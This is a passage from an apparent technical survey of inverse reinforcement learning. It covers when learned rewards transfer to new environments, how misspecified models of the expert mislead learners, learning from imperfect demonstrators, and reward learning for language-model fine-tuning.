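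The assumption that the expert is soft-optimal matters just as much, because an expert who never errs reveals much less about the reward. With a third room, C, that gives 0.5 per step, and doors between all three rooms, such an expert always heads for B. A reward of 0.9 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C therefore fits everything it does. If someone then locks the door to B, a planner using this reward chooses A and earns nothing, although it could earn 0.5 per step in C.

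Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Adding a shaping term to a state-only reward gives a counterexample, because the optimal policy stays the same under any dynamics if the planner recalculates that term. Restricting rewards to the state is therefore convenient but not necessary for transfer. State-only rewards also cannot represent preferences about actions, such as a driver's wish to save fuel.

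In small random MDPs with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. In larger simulations, Fu and colleagues trained policies on the learned reward in an environment with significantly different dynamics. State-only rewards led to optimal or near-optimal behaviour, while methods that did not allow for reward shaping failed.

### What a single environment leaves open

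If the reward can be any function of the state and action, demonstrations from one environment cannot guarantee exact transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove this in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for soft-optimal experts in tasks that may include safety constraints. They say IRL generalises to a set of environments if all the rewards that explain the expert lead to the same behaviour in each of them. For any neighbourhood of the training dynamics, however small, and any level of the constraints, this happens only if every reward that explains the expert equals the true one plus a constant. With two or more states and an unrestricted reward, shaping always gives rewards that explain the expert but differ from the true one by more than a constant.

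The proof shows that the neighbourhood contains two environments where the only rewards that work in both are constant shifts of the true reward. It does not show that using another reward leads to a large loss. For example, if "go" in A began to fail one time in a hundred, a planner using the shaped reward would choose slightly different probabilities from the expert's and lose almost nothing.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show how to recover the reward exactly from one environment. The designer restricts the reward to a weighted sum of features, chosen so that no nonzero combination of them amounts to shaping or to a penalty for breaking a constraint. Anyone who knows the dynamics can check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix.

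Inverse reinforcement learning needs to account for constraints on the expert, because a learner can otherwise infer that the expert dislikes something it was only prohibited from doing. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 36-cell gridworld, the expert could spend only a little time in two restricted areas. The learners were given the expert's exact occupancy, so sampling error did not affect the results. When the restrictions were lifted, learners that had accounted for them lost less than 0.002 in reward per step. Learners that had ignored them lost 0.29 or 0.59, depending on the features, in a task whose best cells gave a reward of 0.5 per step.

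### Watching the expert in two environments

A second environment can remove the ambiguity without restricting the reward. If a soft-optimal expert has the same preferences in both environments, the learner can discard every reward that fits the expert's behaviour in only one. The shaped reward explains the two-room expert's behaviour before the swap, but it implies that the expert will prefer "go" in A after the swap, when the expert prefers "stay".

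To see what survives, list the changes that shaping can make to the four rewards in the original building, for "stay" and "go" in A and then in B:

(0.1a, a − 0.9b, 0.1b, b − 0.9a)

Here a and b can be any numbers. Swapping the buttons in A exchanges the first two entries. The entries for B are the same in both buildings and determine a and b, so a change can belong to both lists only if 0.1a = a − 0.9b. Then a = b, and the change adds the same amount to every reward. Two experts, one in each building, therefore reveal the true reward up to an added constant.

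Cao and colleagues and, in 2022, Rolland, Viano and colleagues gave the general condition for two environments to determine the reward up to a constant. In each environment, a potential of 1 in a single state produces a change in reward, which can be written as a column of numbers. With S states, the two environments give 2S columns, and the matrix they form must have rank 2S − 1, where the one missing dimension corresponds to the undetermined constant.

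The condition assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that the condition can hold and still be of no practical help. Its example also has two rooms and a reward of 1 in B. In one building, the agent's next room is A with probability 75 per cent, whatever the agent does. In the other, the probability is 25 per cent, except that one of the actions in A raises it by a small amount β.

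The rank condition holds for any positive β. Yet both experts act almost at random, so a reward of −1 in B explains them nearly as well as the true reward does. In a third building the agent can choose whether to leave A but can never leave B. A planner with the negated reward loses 4.81 there, averaged over the two starting rooms and counting entropy bonuses. (The paper's formula for this building puts the choice in B instead, but its figures fit the version described here.)

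### How different the environments must be

The remedy is to measure how much two environments differ, not just whether they do. In each environment, the rewards that explain the expert form a flat surface made up of the true reward and its shaped versions. All such surfaces share the direction in which every reward changes by the same amount. The smallest angle between the two surfaces, excluding that direction, is called the second principal angle, θ. If θ is large, a reward close to both surfaces must be close to the true one, up to a constant, but if θ is small, it can still be far from it.

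Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this picture into a bound. If each expert is within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then in any environment with the same states and actions

loss ≤ ε / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

where η and σ are constants that depend on the task and the entropy bonus.

| Second building | Angle with the original | Bound, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons in A swapped | 56° | 1 |
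| Buttons in both rooms swapped | 84° | 0.5 |
| Buttons in A do each other's job one time in 100 | 0.5° | about 13,000 |

The last column assumes the same η and σ throughout. All three buildings satisfy the rank condition, but the third would be a poor choice for a second round of demonstrations.

The bound is useful for such comparisons, but its numerical value is not. With rewards between −1 and 1, a temperature of 1 and half of all runs starting in each room, the published constants multiply ε by about 6 × 10¹⁸ even when the buttons in A are swapped. This factor grows exponentially with the effective horizon. It also grows as the temperature falls, because a more consistent expert reveals less about the actions it avoids. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and leave open the question of when they could be smaller.

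One analysis bounds the loss from using a reward learned from a single expert in a new environment. The bound grows with the largest angle between the old environment and the new one, so a single training environment should resemble the target. When there are two training environments, they should differ from each other as much as possible. In gridworld experiments, wind pushed one expert north and the other east. Stronger wind increased the angle between these two environments, and the learned reward then worked better both when the wind pushed south and when the actions were rearranged.

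### Choosing where to watch

Changing an environment is often cheaper than hiring an expert. A robotics laboratory can easily alter the mass or friction of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose from a fixed list of environments:

1. Observe the expert in each environment in turn until the reward estimate is reliable.
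2. For each environment, estimate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to the changes in reward that the data so far leave uncertain.
3. Observe the expert where the response is strongest, update the reward and return to step 2.

After many demonstrations in the original two rooms, another building with the same buttons would add little. The building with the swapped buttons would score highly, because changes that previously had no effect on behaviour would now affect it.

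The guarantee assumes a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature and a reward that is linear in known features. After N demonstrations, the loss in every environment on the list is at most d⋆d/N, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the listed environments can together reveal, and d⋆ is an effective dimension like the one in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's sample bounds. The length of the list affects only the warm-up in step 1. If the learner instead keeps cycling through the environments, the same analysis gives a bound with the length of the list in place of d.

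The rate is 1/N, rather than the 1/√N that Pinsker's inequality would give, because the loss includes the entropy bonus and so is roughly proportional to the square of the reward error close to a soft-optimal policy. For an unlisted environment, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce this term.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from ten environments, or from just one of them, and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100. In the middle column, the ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the last column some were very similar to each other and others were unlike the rest.

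| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With data from a single environment, the recovered reward did worse than the cloned policy in both columns. The learner could assign rewards to states and actions freely, so the reward remained ambiguous. IRL beat cloning only when its demonstrations came from several environments. When the environments differed evenly, observing the expert in each in turn gave nearly all of the improvement. When they differed unevenly, this was barely better than cloning from one environment, and most of the improvement came from choosing where to observe the expert.

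The saving was larger in a set of 100 random mazes. Active choice without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match taking turns with 100. However, the theorem requires the warm-up, and the version with it caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because a soft-optimal expert wanders at random in them, which shows that no reachable square is better than another. All the tests used small tables of states and simulated experts that fitted the model exactly.

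### Errors that travel with the reward

Even if the learner has settled on one of the many rewards that fit, that reward is only an estimate, and planning in the new environment can magnify its errors. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has expert demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary records, without rewards, from a target environment. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the source, then treat it as known and plan for the target.

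The source step solves a linear equation for a Q-function, as GenPQR does, and derives the reward from the solution. With limited data, the fitted Q-function will not satisfy this equation exactly, and a learner that solves the source equation first and then the target equation carries the error into the target rewards. Hao and colleagues solve the two equations together instead. With the true source dynamics, one could calculate the error in the Q-function from the amount by which the source equation fails to balance, then subtract its effect on the reward. The joint solution does this to a first approximation, but it cannot correct for errors in the estimated dynamics.

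The comparison of the two approaches used a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and 8 treatments. The target environment differed from the source in how patients responded, in the discount factor and in the temperature. The learners had 2,500 expert episodes from the source and 25,000 episodes from the target. At the lowest target temperature, joint estimation cut the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting treatment policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

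The two results are compatible because nearly all of the sequential learner's error came from the values it gave to the treatments it chose, not from choosing different treatments. Joint estimation would therefore help much more with forecasting how well a policy will do than with finding the policy. It also takes the normalisation of the reward as given, so it cannot correct a wrong one.

### Rewards far from the demonstrations

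The transfer theorems also assume a planner that can find the best policy for any reward. In practice, reinforcement learning needs a reward that guides it towards the goal. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that maximum entropy methods can fail to provide this guidance. In their simplest test, a point had to move to the centre of a plane, and four demonstrations showed it approaching from different directions. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the four paths and low everywhere else, which gave little guidance to an agent starting between them.

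BC-IRL instead evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It updates the policy with one reinforcement-learning step, measures how far the new policy's actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the reward in the direction that would have brought them closer. The agent explores during that step, so the reward also has to be useful away from the demonstrations. In the point task, the learned reward rose smoothly towards the centre from all sides.

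From new starting positions, agents trained on this reward finished at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL, whose runs varied widely. Computing the maximum entropy objective exactly still gave 0.36, so AIRL's approximations do not fully explain the gap. But AIRL's agents reached 0.08 with three times as much training. Their reward peaked in nearly the right place, but the agents needed more training to find the peak.

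In a harder test, a robot arm had to reach for goals in a larger region than in the demonstrations, where the goals lay within a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. The table gives success rates for reusing the learned policy and for training a new policy on the learned reward.

| Side of the new region | AIRL, policy | AIRL, reward | BC-IRL, policy | BC-IRL, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 89% | 96% | 94% | 100% |
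| 0.40 m | 57% | 94% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.55 m | 38% | 34% | 48% | 76% |

Rewards clearly transferred better than policies at moderate distances. In the largest region, AIRL's reward lost this advantage, while BC-IRL's kept it. These tests changed the starting positions and goals but not the dynamics, so they do not show whether BC-IRL's reward would still work if the buttons were swapped.

### New combinations of familiar parts

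Sometimes the new environment combines a goal and a set of dynamics that the learner has seen separately. A simulated robot may have learned to run fast on one surface and slowly on another, and must now run slowly on the first. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains two neural networks for this purpose. One represents each state in a way that reflects the dynamics and ignores the goal, and the other reflects the goal and ignores the dynamics. The reward for a state is its similarity to the expert's typical states under the same dynamics, plus its similarity to those for the same goal.

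On four simulated robots, ConTraIRL reached 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's return in unseen combinations. An earlier method with one shared representation reached 50 to 57 per cent, although it did as well as ConTraIRL when only the dynamics changed. In simulated care tasks, such as feeding a patient around an obstacle, ConTraIRL succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the next best method 31 per cent.

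These results depended on a lot of extra information. The environment had to label the dynamics, the goal and the current phase of the task, and the learner also saw a fifth of the states from one expert run in the target environment. Given the same target states, successor feature matching, which imitates expert states without transferring a reward, reached 88 to 90 per cent on the four robots. Gui and colleagues varied the share of target states that the learner saw on one robot, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. Halving the share to a tenth reduced ConTraIRL's return from 95 to 53 per cent of the expert's. With no target states, its return was 4 per cent, and the competing methods did equally badly.

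## When the model of the expert is wrong

The transfer theorems assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour, but nobody knows this exactly for people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Neither an optimal expert nor one that errs at random would show this effect. A learner could try to infer the person's way of making decisions along with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal both, even to a learner that prefers simple explanations.

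### Planners and rewards

We can explain a person's behaviour with a reward and a planner, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the resulting policy, so every planner-reward pair that produces this policy fits the evidence equally well.

Many pairs of planner and reward produce the observed policy. For any reward, there is a planner that turns it into that policy, even if the planner has to ignore the reward. The table lists five explanations of the two-room expert, who goes to B and stays there, and shows what happens under each if a machine starts in A and maximises the inferred reward.

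| Planner | Reward | What the machine does | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises return | 1 for each step in B | Goes to B and stays | 9 |
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything | 0 to 9 |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the expert takes | Copies the expert | 9 |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the expert takes | Stays in A | 0 |
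| Minimises return | −1 for each step in B | Stays in A | 0 |

Watching the expert in more buildings may not help. Two buildings were enough to determine a soft-optimal expert's reward only because the learner knew the planner. Without that knowledge, the loss can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for every policy there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss from A is 20, so any policy the machine follows loses at least 10 under some reward that fits the expert's behaviour.

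Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, and argue as follows:

1. A short program can turn any pair that fits into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore not much more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Short programs can also turn the policy into the pairs in the table's three middle rows.
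3. Those three pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, as in the last row, reverses the reward and adds very little length.

"Almost as simple" allows for a constant difference in complexity that depends on the programming language. A typical simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference makes the simpler pair about a thousand times as probable. These steps show that simplicity does not guarantee finding the true pair, but not that it strongly favours a wrong one.

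For that, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further conjecture, that any pair matching human judgements of rationality is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The policy does not settle these details, because cultures differ over which behaviour is rational and individuals change their minds about it. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody can prove it without first defining a reasonable pair, which would probably solve the original problem.

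### What the replies concede

Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding assumptions about rationality. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. IRL researchers already make such an assumption when they choose a Boltzmann or soft-optimal expert. But the data cannot confirm the assumption, so their main point still holds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that if the expert is not soft-optimal, its method still estimates a well-defined reward, but this need not be the agent's own.

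One could also gather other evidence, for instance by asking people what they prefer. Their answers may be more reliable than their actions, or wrong in different ways. But answering is also behaviour, so the learner needs a model of how answers depend on preferences. The two kinds of evidence can also conflict, as they did for the language models whose reported costs often failed to predict their own decisions.

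A more ambitious approach is to learn the expert's biases. Some researchers infer specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the reward. Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a flexible planner that started out noisily rational and then adapted to a systematically irrational agent. This method assumes that people are close to rational. Shah and colleagues also considered learning the planner from examples, which requires tasks where the reward is already known. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out another common assumption, that the person's policy never changes, which is false for anyone still learning the task.

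### Which errors the standard models tolerate

If some assumption about the expert is unavoidable, the practical question is how wrong it can be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines a model as robust to a type of expert if every reward the learner could infer from that expert's policy using the model is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order. The definition assumes that the learner has unlimited data, and it requires that the model be able to produce the observed policy from some reward.

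| Assumed expert | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Wrong temperature only |

Suppose the two-room expert chooses the better action 60 per cent of the time in A and 95 per cent of the time in B. No Boltzmann expert with the true reward behaves like this, because a mistake reduces the return by 0.9 in both rooms. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann expert still identifies the better action in each room, but it infers that a mistake reduces the return seven times as much in B as in A. A soft-optimal expert can also mislead this learner, because it may usually take a slightly worse action to keep more options open.

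None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, as they had presumed in 2022 that it would.

The proof, in Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, uses a distance between rewards. Computing it means removing the effects of shaping and of moving reward between an action's possible outcomes, scaling both rewards to the same length, and halving the remaining difference. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means the rankings are unrelated. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, measured as a share of the range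 of possible returns.

With this measure, Skalse and Abate show exactly which errors the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models tolerate. The expert must behave as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one. A wrong discount factor fails this test because shaping that is harmless at one discount factor changes behaviour at another. Suppose the two-room expert discounts by 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91. The following rewards come from shaping the true ones at 0.91:

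| Room | Stay | Go |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −91 |
| B | 10 | 101 |

With a discount factor of 0.91, these rewards explain an optimal expert's behaviour perfectly, since going to B and staying there is worth 10.1 and staying in A is worth 0. At the correct factor of 0.9, going to B and staying there is worth −1, so the best plan is never to leave A. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount factors, however close, a learner can end up with a reward at least 0.5 away from the true reward, unless the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes.

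An error in the dynamics can have the same result when rewards depend on the next state. For example, an agent on a grid might go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability when it tries to move right. A reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal averages 1, so the agent appears to prefer moving right. If the agent always goes straight, the same reward penalises moving right.

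These are worst cases. A learner that considered only reward functions that are zero in A and positive in B would get the right policy at either discount factor. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction.

Their result on small errors in the observed policy also needs careful interpretation. At a temperature of 1, the soft-optimal expert chooses the action leading to B 50.2 per cent of the time if the reward there is 0.01, and 49.8 per cent if it is −0.01. The two policies are almost identical, although the rewards are opposites, at the maximum distance of 1. Excluding small rewards does not help, because shaping can make a reward large without changing behaviour. Yet a planner that used the wrong sign would lose only 0.09 from A, which is all there is to gain in this task but may be too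 little to matter.

A guarantee on lost return can therefore hold even when errors make the ranking wrong. When Villin and colleagues allow for an expert who is not exactly soft-optimal, or a learner that assumes the wrong temperature for the expert, their transfer bounds gain only an extra term proportional to the expert's suboptimality. They assume rewards are linear in known features, while Skalse and Abate's main results allow any reward.

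### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

Another way to relax the model is to assume only that each demonstrator is not too bad. Earlier methods used rankings for this purpose. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues published in 2019, takes recorded runs that someone has ranked from worse to better. It fits a reward under which the probability that one run beats another is

exp(return of the better run) / [exp(return of the better run) + exp(return of the worse run)]

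The fitted reward can favour behaviour better than any in the records. D-REX (2020) removes the need for a human ranking by cloning the demonstrator, adding increasing amounts of noise to the clone and ranking the noisier runs lower. Kim and colleagues point out that the theory behind these methods guarantees, under certain conditions, that they improve on the demonstrators, but not that they recover the rewards that make the ideal expert optimal. The methods also need one run to be better than another, so they are hard to apply when two people are equally good at different things.

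In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues replace rankings with a declared level of suboptimality. Demonstrator k has occupancy ρᵏ and falls short of the best achievable return by at most εᵏ under the true reward. Occupancies add up to 1, and so do the rewards, which cannot be negative. A reward r is feasible if some function V satisfies the same inequalities as for a single optimal expert, and

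(1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − Σ r(s, a) ρᵏ(s, a) ≤ εᵏ for every demonstrator k

Each demonstrator contributes one linear constraint, and the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them. With a single demonstrator and ε = 0, these rewards form the ordinary feasible reward set, apart from the scaling. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and shrinks it exactly when some reward in the set would make that demonstrator's shortfall larger than declared.

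Two theorems describe how close the rewards the learner keeps come to the feasible set of an ideal expert, whom nobody observes. Both bound the ideal expert's largest shortfall under any of the kept rewards, and assume that the declared levels do not exclude any of the target rewards.

The bound for near-optimal demonstrators is

min over mixtures of { ‖ρ − ρ⋆‖₁ + ε }

where ρ⋆ is the ideal expert's occupancy, and ρ and ε are the average occupancy and declared level of a mixture of demonstrators. If some mixture behaves almost like the ideal expert and has a low declared level, the set contains no badly wrong rewards.

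The coverage theorem does not require good demonstrators. Take a wrong reward r̃, under which the ideal expert falls short by more than δ. Suppose there are a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes the ideal expert optimal, such that k's shortfall under r′ is at most εᵏ and at least εᵏ − δ. Suppose also that changing the reward from r′ to r̃ helps the ideal expert more than it helps k. Then k's shortfall under r̃ is the sum of three parts:

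- the ideal expert's shortfall under r̃, which is more than δ
- the ideal expert's extra benefit from the change, which is positive
- k's shortfall under r′, which is at least εᵏ − δ

The total exceeds εᵏ, so k's constraint excludes r̃. If there is a demonstrator like this for every such wrong reward, the ideal expert falls short by at most δ under any remaining reward. A finite number of demonstrators is enough if the conditions also hold for rewards under which the shortfall is exactly δ.

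### Where likelihoods and rankings fail

Kim and colleagues construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods stay wrong although the constraints work. Suppose there is a single choice between a right and a wrong action. One demonstrator picks the right action 99 per cent of the time and has a declared level of 0.01. Three others always pick the wrong action and have a declared level of 1. If the learner assigns everybody a temperature of 1, the likelihood is highest when all the reward is on the wrong action, because the bad demonstrators outnumber the good one and a Boltzmann model cannot represent somebody who reliably chooses the worse option. Under the constraints, a level of 1 excludes nothing, so the bad demonstrators have no influence. The good one's constraint lets the wrong action's reward exceed the right one's by only about 0.01.

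The ranking example has three actions. One demonstrator takes the best action, two mostly take a mediocre one, and a fourth takes the worst. The estimator is given only the comparisons that rank each of the first three above the fourth, and it puts all the reward on the mediocre action. The example is weak evidence against ranking methods, because the declared levels also rank the best demonstrator above the two mediocre ones. With those comparisons added, the estimator chooses the best action.

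The gridworld test used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the route to a goal. Demonstrators ignored portals they did not know about. Every declared level was 0.1. The table gives the ideal expert's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Constraints | 0.428 | 0.002 |
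| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, no demonstrator knew more than one portal, yet the constraints combined the demonstrators' knowledge. However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, because every policy is optimal for it. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy. The scores alone do not show how well an agent trained on the learned reward would perform.

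They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic questions that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other tools' names. They measured how often the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the constraints, it did so 63.7 per cent of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent after learning from all five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32.3 per cent across the different numbers of demonstrators.

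The task suited the method because its baseline answers had "unknown" in place of every tool, so they differed from the demonstrations only where a demonstrator had named the right tool. Real annotators do not mark their mistakes with "unknown". Kim and colleagues also did not train a model to produce answers using the learned scores, so they did not test the effect on actual tool use.

### When the declared levels are wrong

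The dawdling two-room expert leaves A with probability 1/2 at each step and falls short of the best return by 0.82. In this example, rewards depend only on the room, and the rewards for the two rooms add up to 1. The true reward is 1 in B and 0 in A. The table uses unscaled returns.

| Declared shortfall | Reward in B minus reward in A |
|---|---|
| 8.18 | Anything from −1 to 1 |
| 0.82 | −0.10 to 1 |
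| 0.41 | −0.05 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 |

Overstating the expert's suboptimality keeps rewards that the demonstrations could have ruled out, while understating it excludes the true reward. The learner can't detect the second error from an empty set of rewards, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint. For example, if the dawdler is assumed to be optimal, only constant rewards remain.

If the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. This requires an independent measure of performance, and they leave a more principled method to future work. Their gridworld results are somewhat reassuring, since a single level of 0.1 worked for demonstrators of very different quality.

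### People with limited foresight

Researchers can make the planner more realistic instead of leaving it unspecified. People look only a limited distance ahead, and how far depends on the situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds this into AIRL. Its method, SC-AIRL, trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy counts rewards explicitly for a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. A router network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each state by maximising the likelihood of the participants' actions.

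They tested the method on records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's in traffic situations not used in training.

| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture of depths fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
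| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The comparison with the fixed mixture best isolates the benefit of letting foresight vary with the state, because both models use the same policies. That benefit is 3 to 4 percentage points. In simulated runs, SC-AIRL also came slightly closer than cloning to the participants' success rates, although cloning predicted individual actions best.

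The richer planner changed the reward only a little. SC-AIRL's rewards correlated with standard AIRL's at about 0.75 on average for road crossing and 0.86 on the highway, not far from the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. Most of the improvement in prediction therefore seems to come from a better account of how people plan, and the study does not show that the reward is closer to what people want.

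The study also checked the inferred foresight against questionnaires. People whose foresight varied less between states reported more anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task score. More impulsive people changed their foresight more near vehicles on the highway (a correlation of 0.42 after the same control). The highway measure was poorly reproducible between training runs (0.17 to 0.28), so this is weak evidence that the model measures real foresight.

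Predictive accuracy cannot settle the matter either. Behaviour cloning predicts actions best here, yet it needs no reward, like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, which acts the same way whatever the reward. A more direct test would be to change how far ahead people plan, for instance by putting them under time pressure, and check whether the inferred depth changes too. Kim, Jeong and colleagues propose this experiment but have not yet run it.

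## Learning rewards from demonstrations for language models

Developers fine-tune language models on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses written by people or by a stronger model. Several recent systems learn a reward from the same kind of data.

### Text generation as a decision process

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats the language model as the policy. The starting state is a prompt, each later state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Each action simply appends the chosen token, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The states form a tree because no two sequences of tokens lead to the same state.

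Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each expert token given the text before it, which is behaviour cloning, as Zeng and colleagues point out. By the equivalence theorem, it is also min-max IRL with rewards of the form α log π(a | s). Learning a reward from an equally flexible class and then training a policy on it should therefore lead back to the fine-tuned model. The choice of prompt is the only random event, and it has no effect when the learner trains on the same prompts that the expert answered.

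Language-model training usually replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty of α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. This is the same as keeping the entropy bonus and adding α log π_ref(a | s) to the reward. Zeng and colleagues describe IRL as fine-tuning with the extra constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. If the reward can be anything, the constraint excludes almost no policies, because any policy π that gives every token a positive probability is optimal for the reward α log(π/π_ref).

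Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for a linear version of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which makes the expert's responses more likely and the model's own less likely. The term that makes the model's own responses less likely has no effect on average, because the average gradient of log π over those responses is zero: Σ π∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0.

Zeng and colleagues argue that IRL generalises better than fine-tuning because errors in behavioural cloning grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues' results weaken that argument. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that a language model benefits from practising recovery as a robot does, since it normally can't take back a token. However, a model that reasons before answering can still write a correction.

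### A reward simpler than the policy

In practice, learning a reward first often works better than training the policy directly on the same data. This is puzzling, because neither the reward model nor the policy's own samples can contain more information about what people want than that data does.

Swamy and colleagues investigated this puzzle with models that learned to summarise text from human comparisons of summaries. They compared an offline and an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The offline version learned directly from the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and learned from the best and the worst. Its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whatever the amount of data.

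Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A learner can find a simple reward with relatively little data, and then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. A much smaller reward model chose among summaries about as well as one as large as the policy, which fits this explanation. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so extra samples alone do not seem to explain the gain.

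If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one point at most. It disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge cannot calculate without knowing that summary. An extra round of offline training still improved the overlap score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

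This shortcut is not available when the reward is written as a sum of log π over tokens. Each term behaves like a Q-value, which already reflects the tokens that may follow, so learning the reward is as hard as learning the policy. These experiments used preferences instead of demonstrations and tested only one kind of task, but they fit the earlier conclusion that IRL's advantage over cloning comes from restricting the rewards.

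### What the discriminator sees

Three recent systems learn a reward from demonstrations by adversarial training, as GAIL does. They differ mainly in what they show the discriminator.

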